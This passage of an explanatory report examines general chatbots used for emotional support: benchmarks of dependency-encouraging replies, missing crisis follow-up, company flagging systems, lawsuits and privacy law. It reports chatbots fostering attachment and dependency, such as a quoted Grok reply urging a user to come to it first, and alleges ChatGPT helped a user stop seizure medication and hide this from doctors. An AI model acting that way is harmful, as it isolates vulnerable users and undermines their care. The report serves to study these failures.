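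The company illustrates the behaviour it wants with a sample reply to a user who says they like talking to AI more than to real people. The reply describes the chatbot as an addition to what people give the user and includes a reminder that the user deserves connection with others too. A question follows about what makes these conversations feel easier than talking to people. The answer might reveal why the user avoids others, but the question also encourages the user to keep talking to the chatbot. A counsellor might go on to ask whom the user could see this week.

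Tests by outside researchers suggest that many models do less to discourage dependence. Singh and colleagues report that in an earlier test, INTIMA, models received 368 single messages and most often replied in ways that encouraged companionship. Another test, AnthroBench, used five-turn conversations to look for 14 kinds of humanlike behaviour. For nine of them, at least half of the instances first appeared after the opening turn, so a single-message test would have missed those instances.

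For CoMPASS, Singh and colleagues simulated users who gradually become attached to a chatbot. Claude Sonnet 4 played four people, including a computer science student with a homework question and a recently widowed retiree making small talk. Depending on the conversation, the user came to treat the chatbot as human, became emotionally attached to it, or handed over decisions to it and let it replace other people. Another set of conversations combined all three behaviors, and a control set had none of them. The researchers ran 800 conversations of up to 12 turns with eight models that were free to use in April 2026.

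Automated graders scored each reply from 0 (keeps a boundary) through 1 (neutral) to 3 (actively reinforces the behaviour). These are the averages from the main grader, across all the conversations:

| Model | Accepts human qualities | Encourages attachment | Encourages dependency | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.05 | 0.11 | 0.26 | 0.14 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.08 | 0.24 | 0.46 | 0.26 |
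| GPT-5 nano | 0.15 | 0.29 | 0.74 | 0.39 |
| GPT-5 | 0.15 | 0.35 | 0.71 | 0.40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.55 | 0.91 | 0.95 | 0.80 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.70 | 0.84 | 0.90 | 0.82 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0.65 | 0.86 | 0.95 | 0.82 |
| Older fast version of Grok | 0.83 | 1.14 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

In one of the worst replies, Grok 4.1 Fast told a user, "Yes, come to me first—I'm always here, 24/7, no appointments." When the user escalated in all three ways at once, every model except the two Claude models, six of the eight tested, gave significantly more reinforcing replies than in the control conversations. Models from the same company scored similarly regardless of size, which suggests that a company's training choices matter more than model size.

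The ranking of the models is more reliable than their scores. Claude Sonnet 4 was also the main grader, which could have biased the results towards Claude models, but a second grader, GPT-5.2, put the models in almost the same order. The two graders' scores differed much more on the size of the problem. Claude gave a score of 0 to 52.4% of replies, and GPT-5.2 to only 8.9%. The highest-scoring model's average was about seven times the lowest by Claude's scores and 2.4 times by GPT-5.2's. With GPT-5.2 grading, only four models became significantly worse under combined pressure.

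The simulated users in CoMPASS, like those in SIM-VAIL, kept pushing for bad replies, so ordinary conversations probably contain fewer such replies, though real attachment can develop over months. CoMPASS also scores only what the chatbot writes, not how the user reacts. A reply that keeps a perfect boundary might lead the widowed retiree to call an old colleague or to feel rejected again.

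## What happens when nobody reviews the conversation

A counsellor who suggested that a widowed retiree ring an old colleague would ask at the next appointment how the call went, and change the advice if it had gone badly. A chatbot gets no such feedback unless the retiree comes back and mentions the call. Usually nobody else reads the conversation either, so a mistake can go unnoticed.

### How professionals check their work

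Suppose the man with the missed deadlines told his counsellor that he had thought about suicide but had no plan, and promised to tell his sister. If the session worried her, the counsellor might phone him the next day. She would reread her notes before the next appointment and then ask whether he had told his sister.

In supervision, a therapist describes a case to a colleague, who might notice that she has spent four sessions on a man's marriage and never asked about his drinking. The colleague usually has only her account of the sessions, much as a chatbot has only the user's account of events, so some supervisors also listen to recordings. If the man came to serious harm, her employer or professional body could review her notes to find out what she missed and whether other therapists are likely to miss it too.

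The evidence that supervision helps clients is more limited than its place in professional codes suggests. In a 2006 trial, Matthew Bambling and colleagues randomly assigned 127 people with depression to supervised or unsupervised therapists. The clients of supervised therapists improved more over eight sessions and were less likely to drop out. But the supervised therapists also had a preparatory session before treatment, which may explain some of the difference. Tony Rousmaniere and colleagues (2014) compared 23 supervisors whose trainees had treated more than 6,500 clients, and found that differences between supervisors explained less than 1% of the variation in client outcomes. All of these trainees had a supervisor, so the study can't show how clients would fare without supervision.

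The evidence for following up after a crisis is somewhat better. In a 2018 study by Barbara Stanley and colleagues, some American emergency departments for veterans helped suicidal patients write a safety plan and then phoned them after they went home. Over six months, about 3% of these patients showed suicidal behaviour, compared with about 5% at departments that gave the usual care. The departments weren't assigned at random, and the study can't separate the effect of the calls from that of the plan.

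### What a chatbot's memory does instead

Memory features are a general chatbot's closest equivalent to a counsellor's notes. They can bring a fact from March into a conversation in June, but only once the user starts it. A user could ask ChatGPT to remind him on Thursday to confide in his sister, but he would then be arranging his own follow-up, which people in a bad state are unlikely to do.

Even when the user does return, the chatbot may not ask what happened. In *Remembering Is Not Enough*, Min, Chandra and colleagues (2026) tested this with simulated users based on the donated chat histories of 22 adults who had talked to ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini for at least six months. They built 72 versions of each person, which differed in tone and knowledge of health. A small language model played these users through 60 sessions with an assistant whose memory system was modelled on those of commercial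 chatbots. The memory system dated its notes, so the assistant could work out how much time had passed.

There were 14,256 simulations, divided into three sets. In two sets, the user had a crisis involving suicidal thoughts, self-harm or severe anxiety after 30 sessions of ordinary conversation. In the first of these, the user then went back to everyday subjects and never raised the crisis again. In the second, the user returned to it between one and three times. The third set had no crisis and served as a comparison.

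Three clinicians helped the researchers decide what good support would look like at each stage of recovery. Someone in the middle of a panic attack needs help calming down, so a plan for weekly therapy would be premature. Once they have recovered enough to ask about finding a therapist, they need help with that, and another breathing exercise would come too late. The researchers didn't count advice as premature if the user had asked for it.

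When the user never mentioned the crisis again, 20.8% of the assistant's advice was premature, compared with 14.9% when the user came back to it. Advice that lagged behind the user's recovery was most common after anxiety, at 41.6% of the advice given once the user was ready for more. Mentioning the crisis again didn't significantly reduce lagging advice.

Some of this bad timing might be how the assistant always paces its advice. To check, the researchers compared conversations after a crisis with calm stretches of the same simulation in which the user was in a similar state. Premature advice made up 7.4% of the total after a crisis and 2.3% in the calm stretches. It was most common with users who became upset again and then withdrew, and they are probably also the least able to act on a long-term plan.

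The assistant rarely gave harmful advice. The researchers found something clearly unproductive in only 1.8% of the sessions they scored, and at least one thing clinicians recommend in 68.9%. Omissions were the larger problem. When users didn't bring up the crisis again, the assistant often left out support that the clinicians expected. This happened in 59.3% of sessions after suicidal thoughts, 61.4% after self-harm and 82.7% after anxiety. Most often, the assistant failed to follow up or to help the user plan what to do next. When users did bring up the crisis again, the omission rate after suicidal thoughts fell to 30.8%.

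The assistant gave fuller support to users who raised the subject, but a counsellor's notes are most useful when a client doesn't bring it up. Most of these sessions would also have passed a test that scores only the chatbot's replies.

Some of the omissions may be defensible. A person who asks for a recipe three weeks after a bad night may not want a question about it, and human friends often let such things drop too. The study tested only one assistant, Gemma 4-31B, an openly available Google model that isn't one of the company's main products. Min and colleagues checked how realistic the simulated users were by mixing their messages with the donors' real ones, and reviewers judged about 88% of both the simulated and the real messages to fit the person described. But the crises were scripted, so the study can't show how any of the 22 people would behave in a real crisis.

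### Using software as the supervisor

Since nobody could read billions of messages a day, a second program might do part of a supervisor's job. Szoke, Hutzler and colleagues built one called ASTRA, which reads a whole conversation and looks for eight kinds of problem (*Automated Safety Testing and Reporting Application for Conversational Safety Monitoring*, 2026). Four concern the user, such as thoughts of self-harm, and four concern the chatbot, such as flirting or responding badly to those thoughts. They tested it on 100 conversations that clinicians invented, some with obvious problems and some with subtle ones.

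ASTRA caught every conversation in which the user showed signs of self-harm, with no false alarms. It was less good at catching the chatbot's mistakes, finding 74% of the conversations in which the chatbot handled self-harm badly and 68% of those in which it was rude, repetitive or otherwise inappropriate. Supervision exists largely to catch the practitioner's errors, which is what the software did worst. The test included only errors that clinicians had thought to write, so real ones may be harder to spot.

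Reviewing conversations one at a time, even perfectly, would miss harm that builds up over many. Balcombe, De Leo and colleagues (2026), in *Governance-ready AI in mental health*, describe someone who consults a chatbot before every decision for weeks, calls it the only one who understands, and keeps putting off contact with their clinician. They argue that a developer can fix an unsafe reply by correcting the system, but a pattern like this needs monitoring over time and a clinician who asks about it.

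A program that screens for suicidal thoughts might miss other dangers, such as the one alleged in a recent lawsuit against OpenAI. The parents of Bowen Wan, a 31-year-old engineer with epilepsy, allege that ChatGPT helped her stop taking the medicine that controlled her seizures and encouraged her to hide this from her doctors. She died in February 2026. The New York Times counted at least 158 occasions in her messages on which she expressed worry, according to Realtid's *Föräldrar stämmer OpenAI* (2026). A colleague reviewing a doctor's file would probably have noticed the problem by the tenth, if not the first. OpenAI called the case heartbreaking and said that newer models are better at recognising emergencies.

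### What happens to a flagged message

Companies do review some conversations. OpenAI has described its process in some detail, most recently in *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026). Trusted Contact, an optional feature launched in May 2026, lets an adult name one other adult whom OpenAI may alert in an emergency. Suppose the man with the missed deadlines has named his sister, she has accepted the invitation, and one night he writes that he is going to kill himself.

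1. An automated system detects that he may be talking about self-harm in a way that suggests serious danger.
2. ChatGPT encourages him to contact his sister and suggests ways to start that conversation. It also tells him that OpenAI may notify her. Separately, it can direct him to a crisis line or the emergency services.
3. A small team of trained people reviews the situation. OpenAI aims to do this in under an hour.
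4. If the reviewers think the danger may be serious, his sister gets a short message by email, text or in the app. It tells her that self-harm came up in a worrying way and asks her to check on him. It doesn't include anything he wrote.

This process does not include sending an ambulance. In *Helping people when they need it most* (August 2025), OpenAI said that it was not referring cases of self-harm to the police, to respect users' privacy, but that its reviewers could tell the police about an imminent threat to another person. When it introduced parental controls the following month, it said it was working on a way to contact emergency services if a teenager's life was in danger and it couldn't reach a parent.

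After a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, in February 2026, families of the victims sued OpenAI. They allege that the company had flagged the shooter's account for gun violence and planning but did not tell the authorities (Michigan Public, 2026). OpenAI has told the court that it shouldn't have to meet the standard that requires psychotherapists to warn of a patient's credible threats (Field, 2026, *OpenAI Says It's Not A Therapist In Canadian Shooting Suits*).

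OpenAI can alert a parent when it finds signs of acute distress in a teenager, but only if their accounts are linked. The parents of Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old in Lebanon, allege that he asked ChatGPT about ending his life 23 days before he died in April 2026 and that nobody alerted them, according to LBCI's *Lebanese family sues OpenAI over death of 15-year-old Mathias Habib* (2026).

Other companies have described shorter processes. In December 2025, Anthropic said that a classifier checks conversations with Claude for signs of suicide risk and can display a banner with helplines. Google's Gemini also shows hotline details. The parental controls Google announced for Gemini in 2025 let parents switch it off and notified them when a child first used it, but that notice did not warn them about what the child had written. Neither company described alerting a relative or friend of an adult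 in danger.

OpenAI's announcement leaves out most of what an outsider would need to judge whether the process works. It gives no figures for how many alerts the company sends, how many are mistaken, how many people in danger the system misses, or how often reviewers meet the one-hour target. It also doesn't mention anyone asking the sister afterwards what she found. Without that follow-up, reviewers can't learn which of their decisions were right.

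The feature also works only if the user has someone to name. A user who turned to ChatGPT because he had nobody to talk to may leave the setting blank, and the chatbot's reply may then be the only help he gets.

### Adam Raine

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from Orange County, California, died by suicide in April 2025. His parents learned what he had been discussing with ChatGPT only when they searched his devices after his death, and they sued OpenAI that August. In their *First Amended Complaint*, they allege that OpenAI's systems had been recording his decline for months.

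According to the complaint, OpenAI's moderation software scored every message and image for the likelihood that it concerned self-harm. It flagged 377 messages, of which 181 scored above 50% and 23 above 90%. The number of flagged messages rose from two or three a week in December 2024 to more than 20 a week by April. The family also alleges that ChatGPT's memory held his age and his description of the chatbot as his "primary lifeline".

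The complaint also counts 1,275 mentions of suicide by ChatGPT, about six times as many as by Adam. That figure is hard to interpret because ChatGPT also mentions suicide when it urges someone to call a suicide hotline. The weekly counts of flagged messages are more informative. A detector that judges each message separately could treat many of these messages as borderline, and false alarms are so common that a company can't act on every borderline score. But a person who saw flags on a 16-year-old's account rise about tenfold in four months would have had good reason to look further.

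OpenAI denied responsibility in its November 2025 answer to the suit, saying that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times and that he had broken its terms of use by getting around its safeguards. If both sides' figures are right, he kept receiving the same advice and nobody found out whether he had followed it, whereas a counsellor whose client ignored two referrals would try something else.

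This case is one of 13 lawsuits over ChatGPT and mental health that a San Francisco judge ordered to proceed together in January 2026 (Daily Journal, *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides*, 2026). In August another judge approved the team of lawyers who will lead for the families (MLex, *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases*, 2026). In December the families were still trying to establish whether the law can hold OpenAI responsible (KQED, *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight*, 2026). The allegations about what OpenAI's systems flagged therefore remain unproven.

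### Sophie Rottenberg

Sophie Rottenberg died by suicide in February 2025, at age 29. Five months later, her parents discovered that she had confided for months in Harry, a ChatGPT persona she had instructed to act as a therapist. Her mother, the journalist Laura Reiley, described the conversations in an essay for The New York Times in August 2025.

Reiley says that much of what the chatbot wrote to her daughter, Sophie, was sensible. It urged Sophie to reach out to other people and get professional help, and it suggested a safety plan. Sophie was seeing a therapist, but she told the chatbot that she hadn't mentioned her suicidal thoughts to anyone and didn't intend to. Reiley argues that the chatbot made it easier for Sophie to hide the worst of her distress from the people who might have helped, though she doesn't claim that it killed her daughter.

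Harry's replies might well have received good marks if tested one at a time. But nothing connected the conversation to the therapist who was already treating Sophie. She might have hidden her thoughts even without chatbots, as many patients do, so the case can't show that a different system would have saved her.

### When a clinician calls

*Human-in-the-Loop Suicide Risk Detection and Clinical Escalation* (Glasner, Michero and Stewart, 2026) describes a test of a much more active system with Sona, a purpose-built mental health chatbot. American adults recruited online gave their contact details and then used the chatbot. Before screening began, the app told them that a member of the clinical team might phone if their answers raised concerns.

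In the first phase, 624 people filled in a standard depression questionnaire, which includes a question about thoughts of death or self-harm. Any answer other than "not at all" sent an alert to the clinicians, and 81 people (13%) triggered one. In the second phase, the researchers recruited 650 people with at least mild symptoms and added a classifier that checked each conversation after it ended. Over 30 days, 172 people (26.5%) triggered at least one alert.

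On average, the clinicians first tried to reach the person about 11 minutes after an alert, and always in less than an hour in the cases with a recorded time. But they reached only 31% of the people in the first phase. In the second, when they could also send text messages, they reached 42%.

Of the 284 alerts in the second phase, 234 came from the questionnaire and only 50 from conversations. Classifier errors don't seem to explain the difference, since in a separate test on conversations labelled by experts, the classifier caught all 58 in which someone was actively suicidal and wrongly flagged 2 of 309 others. Many people who report suicidal thoughts on a questionnaire apparently don't mention them in conversation, or don't mention them clearly enough to trigger an alert. A general chatbot that waits for users to mention suicide would probably miss most of these people too.

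One participant's case shows the value of trying again. After the first alert, at the start of the study, the clinicians could not reach the person by phone, text or email. A month later, the questionnaire triggered another alert. This time the person answered text messages and disclosed current suicidal thoughts and a concrete plan, but declined to make a safety plan. The clinician asked the county crisis service for a welfare check. Police visited, the person denied any intention to die, and the crisis service followed up.

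Clinicians completed 71 full risk assessments in the second phase, and the case above was the only acute one. In 40 of the others, the person reported recent suicidal thoughts or past attempts but no suicidal thoughts at that moment, and in 30 they reported neither. The study had no comparison group, so it can't show whether the calls prevented any harm. The people the clinicians never reached may also have been in more danger than those who picked up.

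Doing the same for a general chatbot would take far more staff. If about 1.35 million ChatGPT users a week show signs of suicidal planning, as OpenAI's estimate implies, spending half an hour on each would take 675,000 hours a week, which is full-time work for nearly 17,000 people, not counting false alarms. Sona's clinicians also had a phone number for everyone, whereas many people use ChatGPT without giving one.

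### How clinicians can ask about chatbot use

Many people who confide in a chatbot also see a professional, who could review the conversations that the company doesn't. But patients often don't mention their chatbot use, so the therapist usually has to ask. *The AWARE Framework for Assessing Patients’ Use of AI* (Hudon, Bhat and colleagues, 2026) proposes questions in five areas.

| Area | What the clinician asks about |
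|---|---|
| AI use | Which chatbots the patient uses, how often, and what personal or health information they share |
| Why | When they turn to a chatbot rather than a person, and what it gives them that other people don't |
| Attachment | How they would describe the relationship, and what it is like when they can't use it |
| Reality and risk | Whether it has changed their beliefs, treatment or important decisions, and whether they have discussed suicide with it |
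| Effect on functioning | What it has done to their sleep, work, relationships and treatment |

The same amount of chatbot use can mean very different things. If the man with the missed deadlines mentions that he spends an hour a night with ChatGPT, his counsellor might ask what he uses it for that he doesn't bring to her. He might say that it helps him write emails to his wife's solicitor. Or he might admit that he talks to it about not wanting to wake up. She would then stop asking about chatbots and assess his risk of suicide in the usual way. Hudon and colleagues stress that their questions don't replace that assessment.

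The framework is based on published research and its creators' own judgement, and nobody has yet tested whether it brings out anything that ordinary questions miss. Patients can lie about using a chatbot as easily as about suicidal thoughts. But admitting to using ChatGPT is much less frightening than admitting to wanting to die, and it might make the harder subject easier to raise. The framework's questions can't help people who have no clinician to ask them.

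### Whether people confide because nobody is watching

One objection to all of these measures is that many people talk to a chatbot because no one else will find out. Users in the KFF and Belgian surveys gave privacy and anonymity among their reasons. Reiley suggests that her daughter Sophie may have kept her darkest thoughts from her therapist because she feared what would follow, since a therapist can break confidentiality and, in extreme cases, have a patient committed to hospital. If chatbots also broke confidentiality, people like Sophie might hide such thoughts from them too, and the chatbots could then not even advise them to seek help.

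An alert can also do harm directly. A teenager might be in distress because of the parent who receives the alert, and a police visit can frighten or endanger someone in a crisis. Some alerts will be mistaken, so some of these intrusions would affect people who were never at risk.

The Sona study offers some evidence against the objection. Its users had been told that a clinician might phone, and many reported suicidal thoughts anyway. Most of those the clinicians tried and failed to reach kept using the chatbot (48 of 56 in the first phase and 55 of 99 in the second). The researchers interviewed seven participants who had triggered an alert, and several were glad that someone had called. One said that it "made me respect the app more".

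However, that evidence is weaker than it looks. Several interviewees, including some who remembered the warning, were surprised by the call because they hadn't believed anyone would ring. They may have been candid because they assumed they were alone with a machine. People who agree to an interview after such a call are also likely to be the ones who didn't mind it, and more than half of those who triggered alerts never responded. One interviewee was uneasy about giving an emergency contact's number to a stranger who had phoned unexpectedly.

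The objection also rests on the false premise that conversations with a general chatbot are private now. The company stores them, its software may scan them, and in some cases its staff may read them. Users who think their conversations are private may also wrongly believe that someone would step in if things got bad enough. Telling users plainly what happens to their messages would correct both mistakes, though some might then say less.

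Some kinds of review intrude very little on users' privacy. A chatbot with memory switched on could begin the next conversation by asking what happened after the last one, without anyone reading either conversation. Users could decide in advance whether they want such questions, as they can now decide whether to name a trusted contact. Companies could also have clinicians study samples of conversations, with names removed, to find errors the software keeps making. This would be closer to supervision than an alert is, because its purpose is to correct the chatbot.

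None of this would help someone in immediate danger who has refused every kind of contact, and for that person privacy and safety do conflict. Crisis lines face the same conflict. Some send help without the caller's consent if they believe a life is at risk, while others promise never to do so because they think more people will call as a result. Chatbot companies could learn which approach works better for their users by telling randomly chosen groups about different levels of review, then comparing how much each group discloses and whether its members get help.

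## Confidentiality, professional duties and legal responsibility

Suppose the man with the missed deadlines is getting divorced, and he and his wife both want custody of their children. Her lawyer wants to know whether he has ever thought of suicide. In the United States, he can usually stop a licensed therapist from revealing what he said in their sessions, but if he typed the same things to ChatGPT, the lawyer may be able to read them.

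### A therapist, a coach and a chatbot compared

| | Licensed therapist | Coach without a licence | General chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidentiality | Required by law, with a privilege in court | Depends on the contract and any code of practice | Depends on the company's privacy policy |
| Duty to act on danger | Often a legal duty | Usually only a professional code, if any | Company policy, plus crisis rules in some states |
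| Complaints | A licensing board, which can end the therapist's career | A professional body, if the coach belongs to one | The company or a consumer protection agency |
| Liability | Malpractice | Breach of contract or ordinary negligence | Product liability and consumer law, mostly untested |

A privilege is a right to keep a conversation out of legal proceedings. It is stronger than ordinary confidentiality, which a court can usually override. The US Supreme Court recognised a privilege for psychotherapists and their patients in 1996. It belongs to the patient and has exceptions. In *Ian McLaughlin v. Lily Chin* (2025), a therapist refused to hand over his therapy notes. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Louisiana agreed that the notes were privileged but granted the request for them because the patient hadn't opposed it.

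Many states also require a therapist to act when a patient seriously threatens someone, for instance by warning that person or calling the police.

A coach's client has much less protection than a therapist's client. No legal privilege covers their conversations with the coach, and a coach who belongs to no professional body answers only to the courts. The International Coaching Federation hears complaints about its members, but a coach it expels can keep coaching. Someone who replaces a coach with ChatGPT therefore gives up fewer legal protections than someone who replaces a therapist. But a chatbot company normally keeps a word-for-word record of every session, which few coaches do.

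### What happens to the messages

OpenAI stores conversations on its servers so that users can return to them. Temporary chats disappear within 30 days, but the company can keep information longer for safety or legal reasons, according to Digital Trends' *Personal chats with ChatGPT are increasingly appearing in courts*. In May 2025, a judge in a copyright case ordered OpenAI to retain all users' queries despite its privacy policies, as Lubbe and Epstein (2025) describe in *Young People Are Using ChatGPT for Therapy, but the Conversations Lack Privacy*. That requirement ended later in the year, but until then, users who deleted a painful conversation couldn't be sure it was gone.

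Companies may use conversations to train later models. OpenAI and Anthropic let consumers opt out of this, but the companies can still store messages, scan them for signs of danger, have staff read some of them or hand them to a court. The main US health privacy law, HIPAA, binds health providers, insurers and the firms that handle data for them, so it usually doesn't apply when someone tells a general chatbot about their depression.

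Companies could also use what people type for advertising. When OpenAI announced in January 2026 that it would test advertisements in ChatGPT, it promised not to sell conversations to advertisers or to place ads near sensitive subjects such as health and mental health. Anthropic said the following month that Claude would stay free of ads. OpenAI's rule on ad placement works only if its software detects that a subject is sensitive. The woman who wanted a stricter schedule might well see an advertisement for a planner, because her request looks like one about productivity.

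Police and lawyers can get conversations from a user's phone or demand them from the company. In the second half of 2025, OpenAI received 75 government requests for content and disclosed data in response to 62 of them, covering 84 accounts. Those accounts are a tiny fraction of ChatGPT's users, but the figures exclude conversations that investigators find on a phone or that opposing parties obtain in private lawsuits. The Washington Post found chatbot conversations in 12 court cases over two years, and Digital Trends notes that the real number could be considerably higher.

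In one of these cases, a teenager identified as R.K.C. was suing social media companies over addiction and harm to his mental health. He had asked ChatGPT what his father meant by a remark about a million-dollar settlement, and his conversations became part of the public record. His lawyer said that a 15-year-old may tell a chatbot things he would not tell a counsellor, without realising that they could appear in an expert report for the other side. World Journal's *和ChatGPT談心變呈堂證供 至少1案定罪* also describes a Florida man who told ChatGPT that he planned to rape and shoot his former girlfriend. OpenAI reported him to the FBI, as a therapist might also have had to do, and he later pleaded guilty to charges that included stalking.

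### Rulings on privilege

The first American ruling on whether a chatbot conversation can be privileged concerned legal advice. In *United States of America v. Bradley Heppner*, Judge Rakoff (2026) held that prosecutors could read about 31 documents recording Heppner's conversations with Claude. Heppner, an executive accused of defrauding investors, had used Claude to work out his defence, and the FBI had seized the documents.

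He gave three reasons for rejecting attorney-client privilege:

- Claude is not a lawyer. Recognised privileges require "a trusting human relationship", such as one with a licensed professional who is subject to discipline.
- The conversations were not confidential. Anthropic's privacy policy told users that the company collected their messages, used them for training and could disclose them to third parties, including regulators.
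- Heppner had not sought legal advice from Claude, which disclaims giving any. Rakoff called this a closer question, because Heppner meant to discuss the results with his lawyers.

The first two reasons would also apply to someone who uses Claude as a therapist. Rakoff suggested that the answer might have been different if Heppner's lawyers had told him to use Claude, since it might then have counted as their agent. A patient whose therapist had assigned the conversations might make a similar argument.

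Other courts have been more protective. In June 2026, the Texas Business Court ruled that a non-lawyer's ChatGPT conversations can be protected as work product, meaning material prepared for a lawsuit. Foley & Lardner's *Texas Business Court Weighs In on Discoverability of AI Prompts* (2026) explains that a party loses this protection by giving the material to an opponent or making it much easier for an opponent to get. The Texas court agreed with two federal courts that sharing material with an AI tool does neither, and it rejected Rakoff's reasoning. The Employer Handbook's *The Civil Case That Brings Some Sanity to the AI Privilege Debate* (2026) argues that one of the federal rulings, in an employment lawsuit where a woman represented herself, doesn't conflict with the criminal case.

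This disagreement matters little to people who use a chatbot for support. The man's conversation with ChatGPT might count as work product if he asks how to prepare for the custody hearing. But none of these rulings would protect him if he tells it that he doesn't want to wake up in the morning, because he isn't preparing for a lawsuit.

Users can also lose control of their conversations through a lawsuit they are not involved in. In January 2026, a federal judge upheld an order for OpenAI to give 20 million ChatGPT conversations to the newspapers and writers suing it over copyright. Lee (2026), in *OpenAI Loses Privacy Gambit*, reports that the judge accepted that users had "sincere" privacy interests, but thought the limited size of the sample, the removal of identifying details, and a court order restricting use of the material gave them enough protection. These safeguards make it unlikely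 that a stranger would identify anyone, but people who know a couple may still recognise a long account of their marriage.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has argued that sensitive AI conversations should eventually be protected like conversations with doctors and lawyers. The company has asked a court to dismiss a privacy lawsuit, arguing that the user agreed to terms allowing disclosure of her prompts to third parties, according to MediaPost's *OpenAI Pushes Judge To Throw Out Privacy Suit* (2026). The two positions are compatible, since Altman was describing what the law should become. But a broad privilege could hide evidence of planned violence, or of a chatbot's own failures, unless lawmakers wrote exceptions for both.

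### Which laws reach a general chatbot

American states have passed most of the laws written specifically for this kind of use. The Illinois General Assembly's *Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act* and the Nevada Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 406* (2025) restrict AI therapy. The Utah Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Applications Relating to Mental Health* (2025) sets conditions for mental health chatbots. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) and a similar New York law cover companion chatbots. California added a second law, SB 1119, in September 2026.

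| Law | Status in December 2026 | Main rule | Does it reach a general chatbot? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois act | In force since August 2025 | No therapy through AI without a licensed professional | Probably not, unless the company offers it as therapy |
| Nevada AB 406 | In force since July 2025 | No AI programmed to provide mental health care, and no claims that an AI can provide it | Only the ban on claims |
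| Utah HB 452 | In force since May 2025 | Disclosure, privacy and advertising rules | Possibly |
| New York companion law | In force since November 2025 | Crisis referrals and reminders that the user is talking to a machine | Possibly, depending on its features |
| California SB 243 | In force since January 2026 | Crisis protocol, disclosure and protections for minors | Probably |
| California SB 1119 | Signed in September 2026 | Child safety audits and parental alerts | Probably, for young users |

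The Illinois act defines therapy broadly, as services to "diagnose, treat, or improve" someone's mental health, which, read literally, could cover a chatbot that comforts a grieving user. But the act exempts self-help materials that don't claim to offer therapy, and its sponsor said the target was a bot "pretending to be a therapist", according to Marketplace's *New Illinois law restricts use of AI in psychotherapy* (2025). Much of the act instead restricts therapists, who may not let an AI system talk to a client as part of treatment. Clients can still use ChatGPT on their own.

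Nevada's ban covers only AI "specifically programmed" to provide what would count as professional mental health care if a person provided it, which leaves out ChatGPT. Its separate ban on claiming that AI can provide such care is wider. It covers implied claims and any that a company knowingly causes its chatbot to make. If a user tells ChatGPT to act as a therapist, as Sophie Rottenberg did, the company probably hasn't knowingly caused the claim. The fine is up to $15,000 per violation, compared with up to $10,000 in Illinois.

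Utah's law can apply even if a company never mentions therapy. It covers a chatbot that holds conversations like those with a therapist if "a reasonable person would believe" it can provide therapy or help a user manage a mental health condition. Plenty of ChatGPT users seem to believe this, though a court might decide they are only looking for information. If the law did apply to ChatGPT, OpenAI could not sell what Utah users typed or use it to choose which advertisements they saw.

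California's SB 243 is the law most likely to reach general-purpose chatbots because it defines a companion chatbot by what it can do. The definition covers systems that give humanlike replies and can meet a user's social needs, for example by sustaining a relationship over several conversations. The law excludes customer service bots and some other products, but the law firm Bass, Berry & Sims points out that a chatbot's purpose doesn't otherwise determine whether it is covered. Crowell & Moring's *New Calif. Chatbot Bill May Make AI Assistants Into Liabilities* warned that the definition might capture virtual assistants.

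California's SB 243 doesn't prohibit chatbots from giving coaching or comfort, but it requires operators to have a protocol for users who express suicidal thoughts. People injured by a violation can sue. From July 2027, operators must also report each year to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention, including how many crisis referrals they made.

SB 1119 is named after Adam Raine, who used ChatGPT, so its supporters apparently consider ChatGPT a companion chatbot. OpenAI publicly supported the law, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Newsom signs bills that aim to make social media, AI chatbots safer* (2026). Mondaq's *California Signs Nation-Leading AI Chatbot And Social Media Laws* (2026) describes it as the first in the country to require independent child safety audits and annual risk assessments. According to CalMatters' *Newsom Signed 13 New Laws to Protect Kids from Technology* (2026),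 it also restricts targeted advertising and sets time limits for young users, but none of these provisions does much for adults.

Manatt Health's *Health AI Policy Tracker* (2026) counted twelve chatbot laws enacted in eleven states by July 2026. Ten require operators to detect and respond to signs of a mental health crisis, and six forbid chatbots from posing as mental health providers. Most are not yet in force. Those in Washington, Oregon, Colorado and Rhode Island take effect on 1 January 2027, and those in Georgia, Idaho and Iowa in July 2027.

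Five states also restricted AI therapy in 2026 (Becker's Behavioral Health, *5 states restrict AI therapy chatbots in 2026*, 2026). The laws in Colorado, Maine, Tennessee and Vermont are in force. Becker's says Rhode Island's takes effect in January 2027, but Manatt Health lists a Rhode Island psychotherapy law as in force since June 2026. Like the Illinois and Nevada laws, these mainly concern therapists and products that claim to offer therapy. Vermont's, for example, forbids companies from offering mental health services to the public, including through AI, unless a professional provides them.

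### Who pays when advice does harm

A patient who sues a therapist for malpractice must show that the care fell below the standard of a competent therapist and caused harm. Courts have no comparable standard for a general chatbot, so families and governments are trying other legal arguments.

One legal approach treats the chatbot as a defective product. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida allowed a mother to pursue such a claim against Character.AI over the suicide of her 14-year-old son. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury decided whether the design was defective or had caused his death. The case concerned a companion product, and a company that sells a general assistant might argue that it did not design its product to encourage attachment.

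Pennsylvania is trying a different argument against Character.AI, one that doesn't require proof that a patient was injured. In May 2026 the state sued the company for practising medicine without a licence, as Lopopolo (2026) reports in *U.S. states are all over the map on how to regulate AI*. A state investigator posing as a patient had found a character called Emilie that claimed to be a psychiatrist, gave a licence number that the state considers invalid and offered to assess whether medication might help. The argument would be much harder to use against a chatbot that consistently tells people it isn't a doctor. No court had ruled on the claim as of Manatt Health's July survey.

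Legislators could also write new liability rules. Manatt Health counted about 20 state bills on AI liability in 2026, none of which had passed by July. A failed Louisiana bill would have made chatbot providers strictly liable, meaning they would have to pay for injuries their chatbot caused even if they had taken reasonable care. Under strict liability, families would not have to prove carelessness, which is difficult, but they would still have to show that the chatbot caused the harm.

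### Why medical device rules rarely apply

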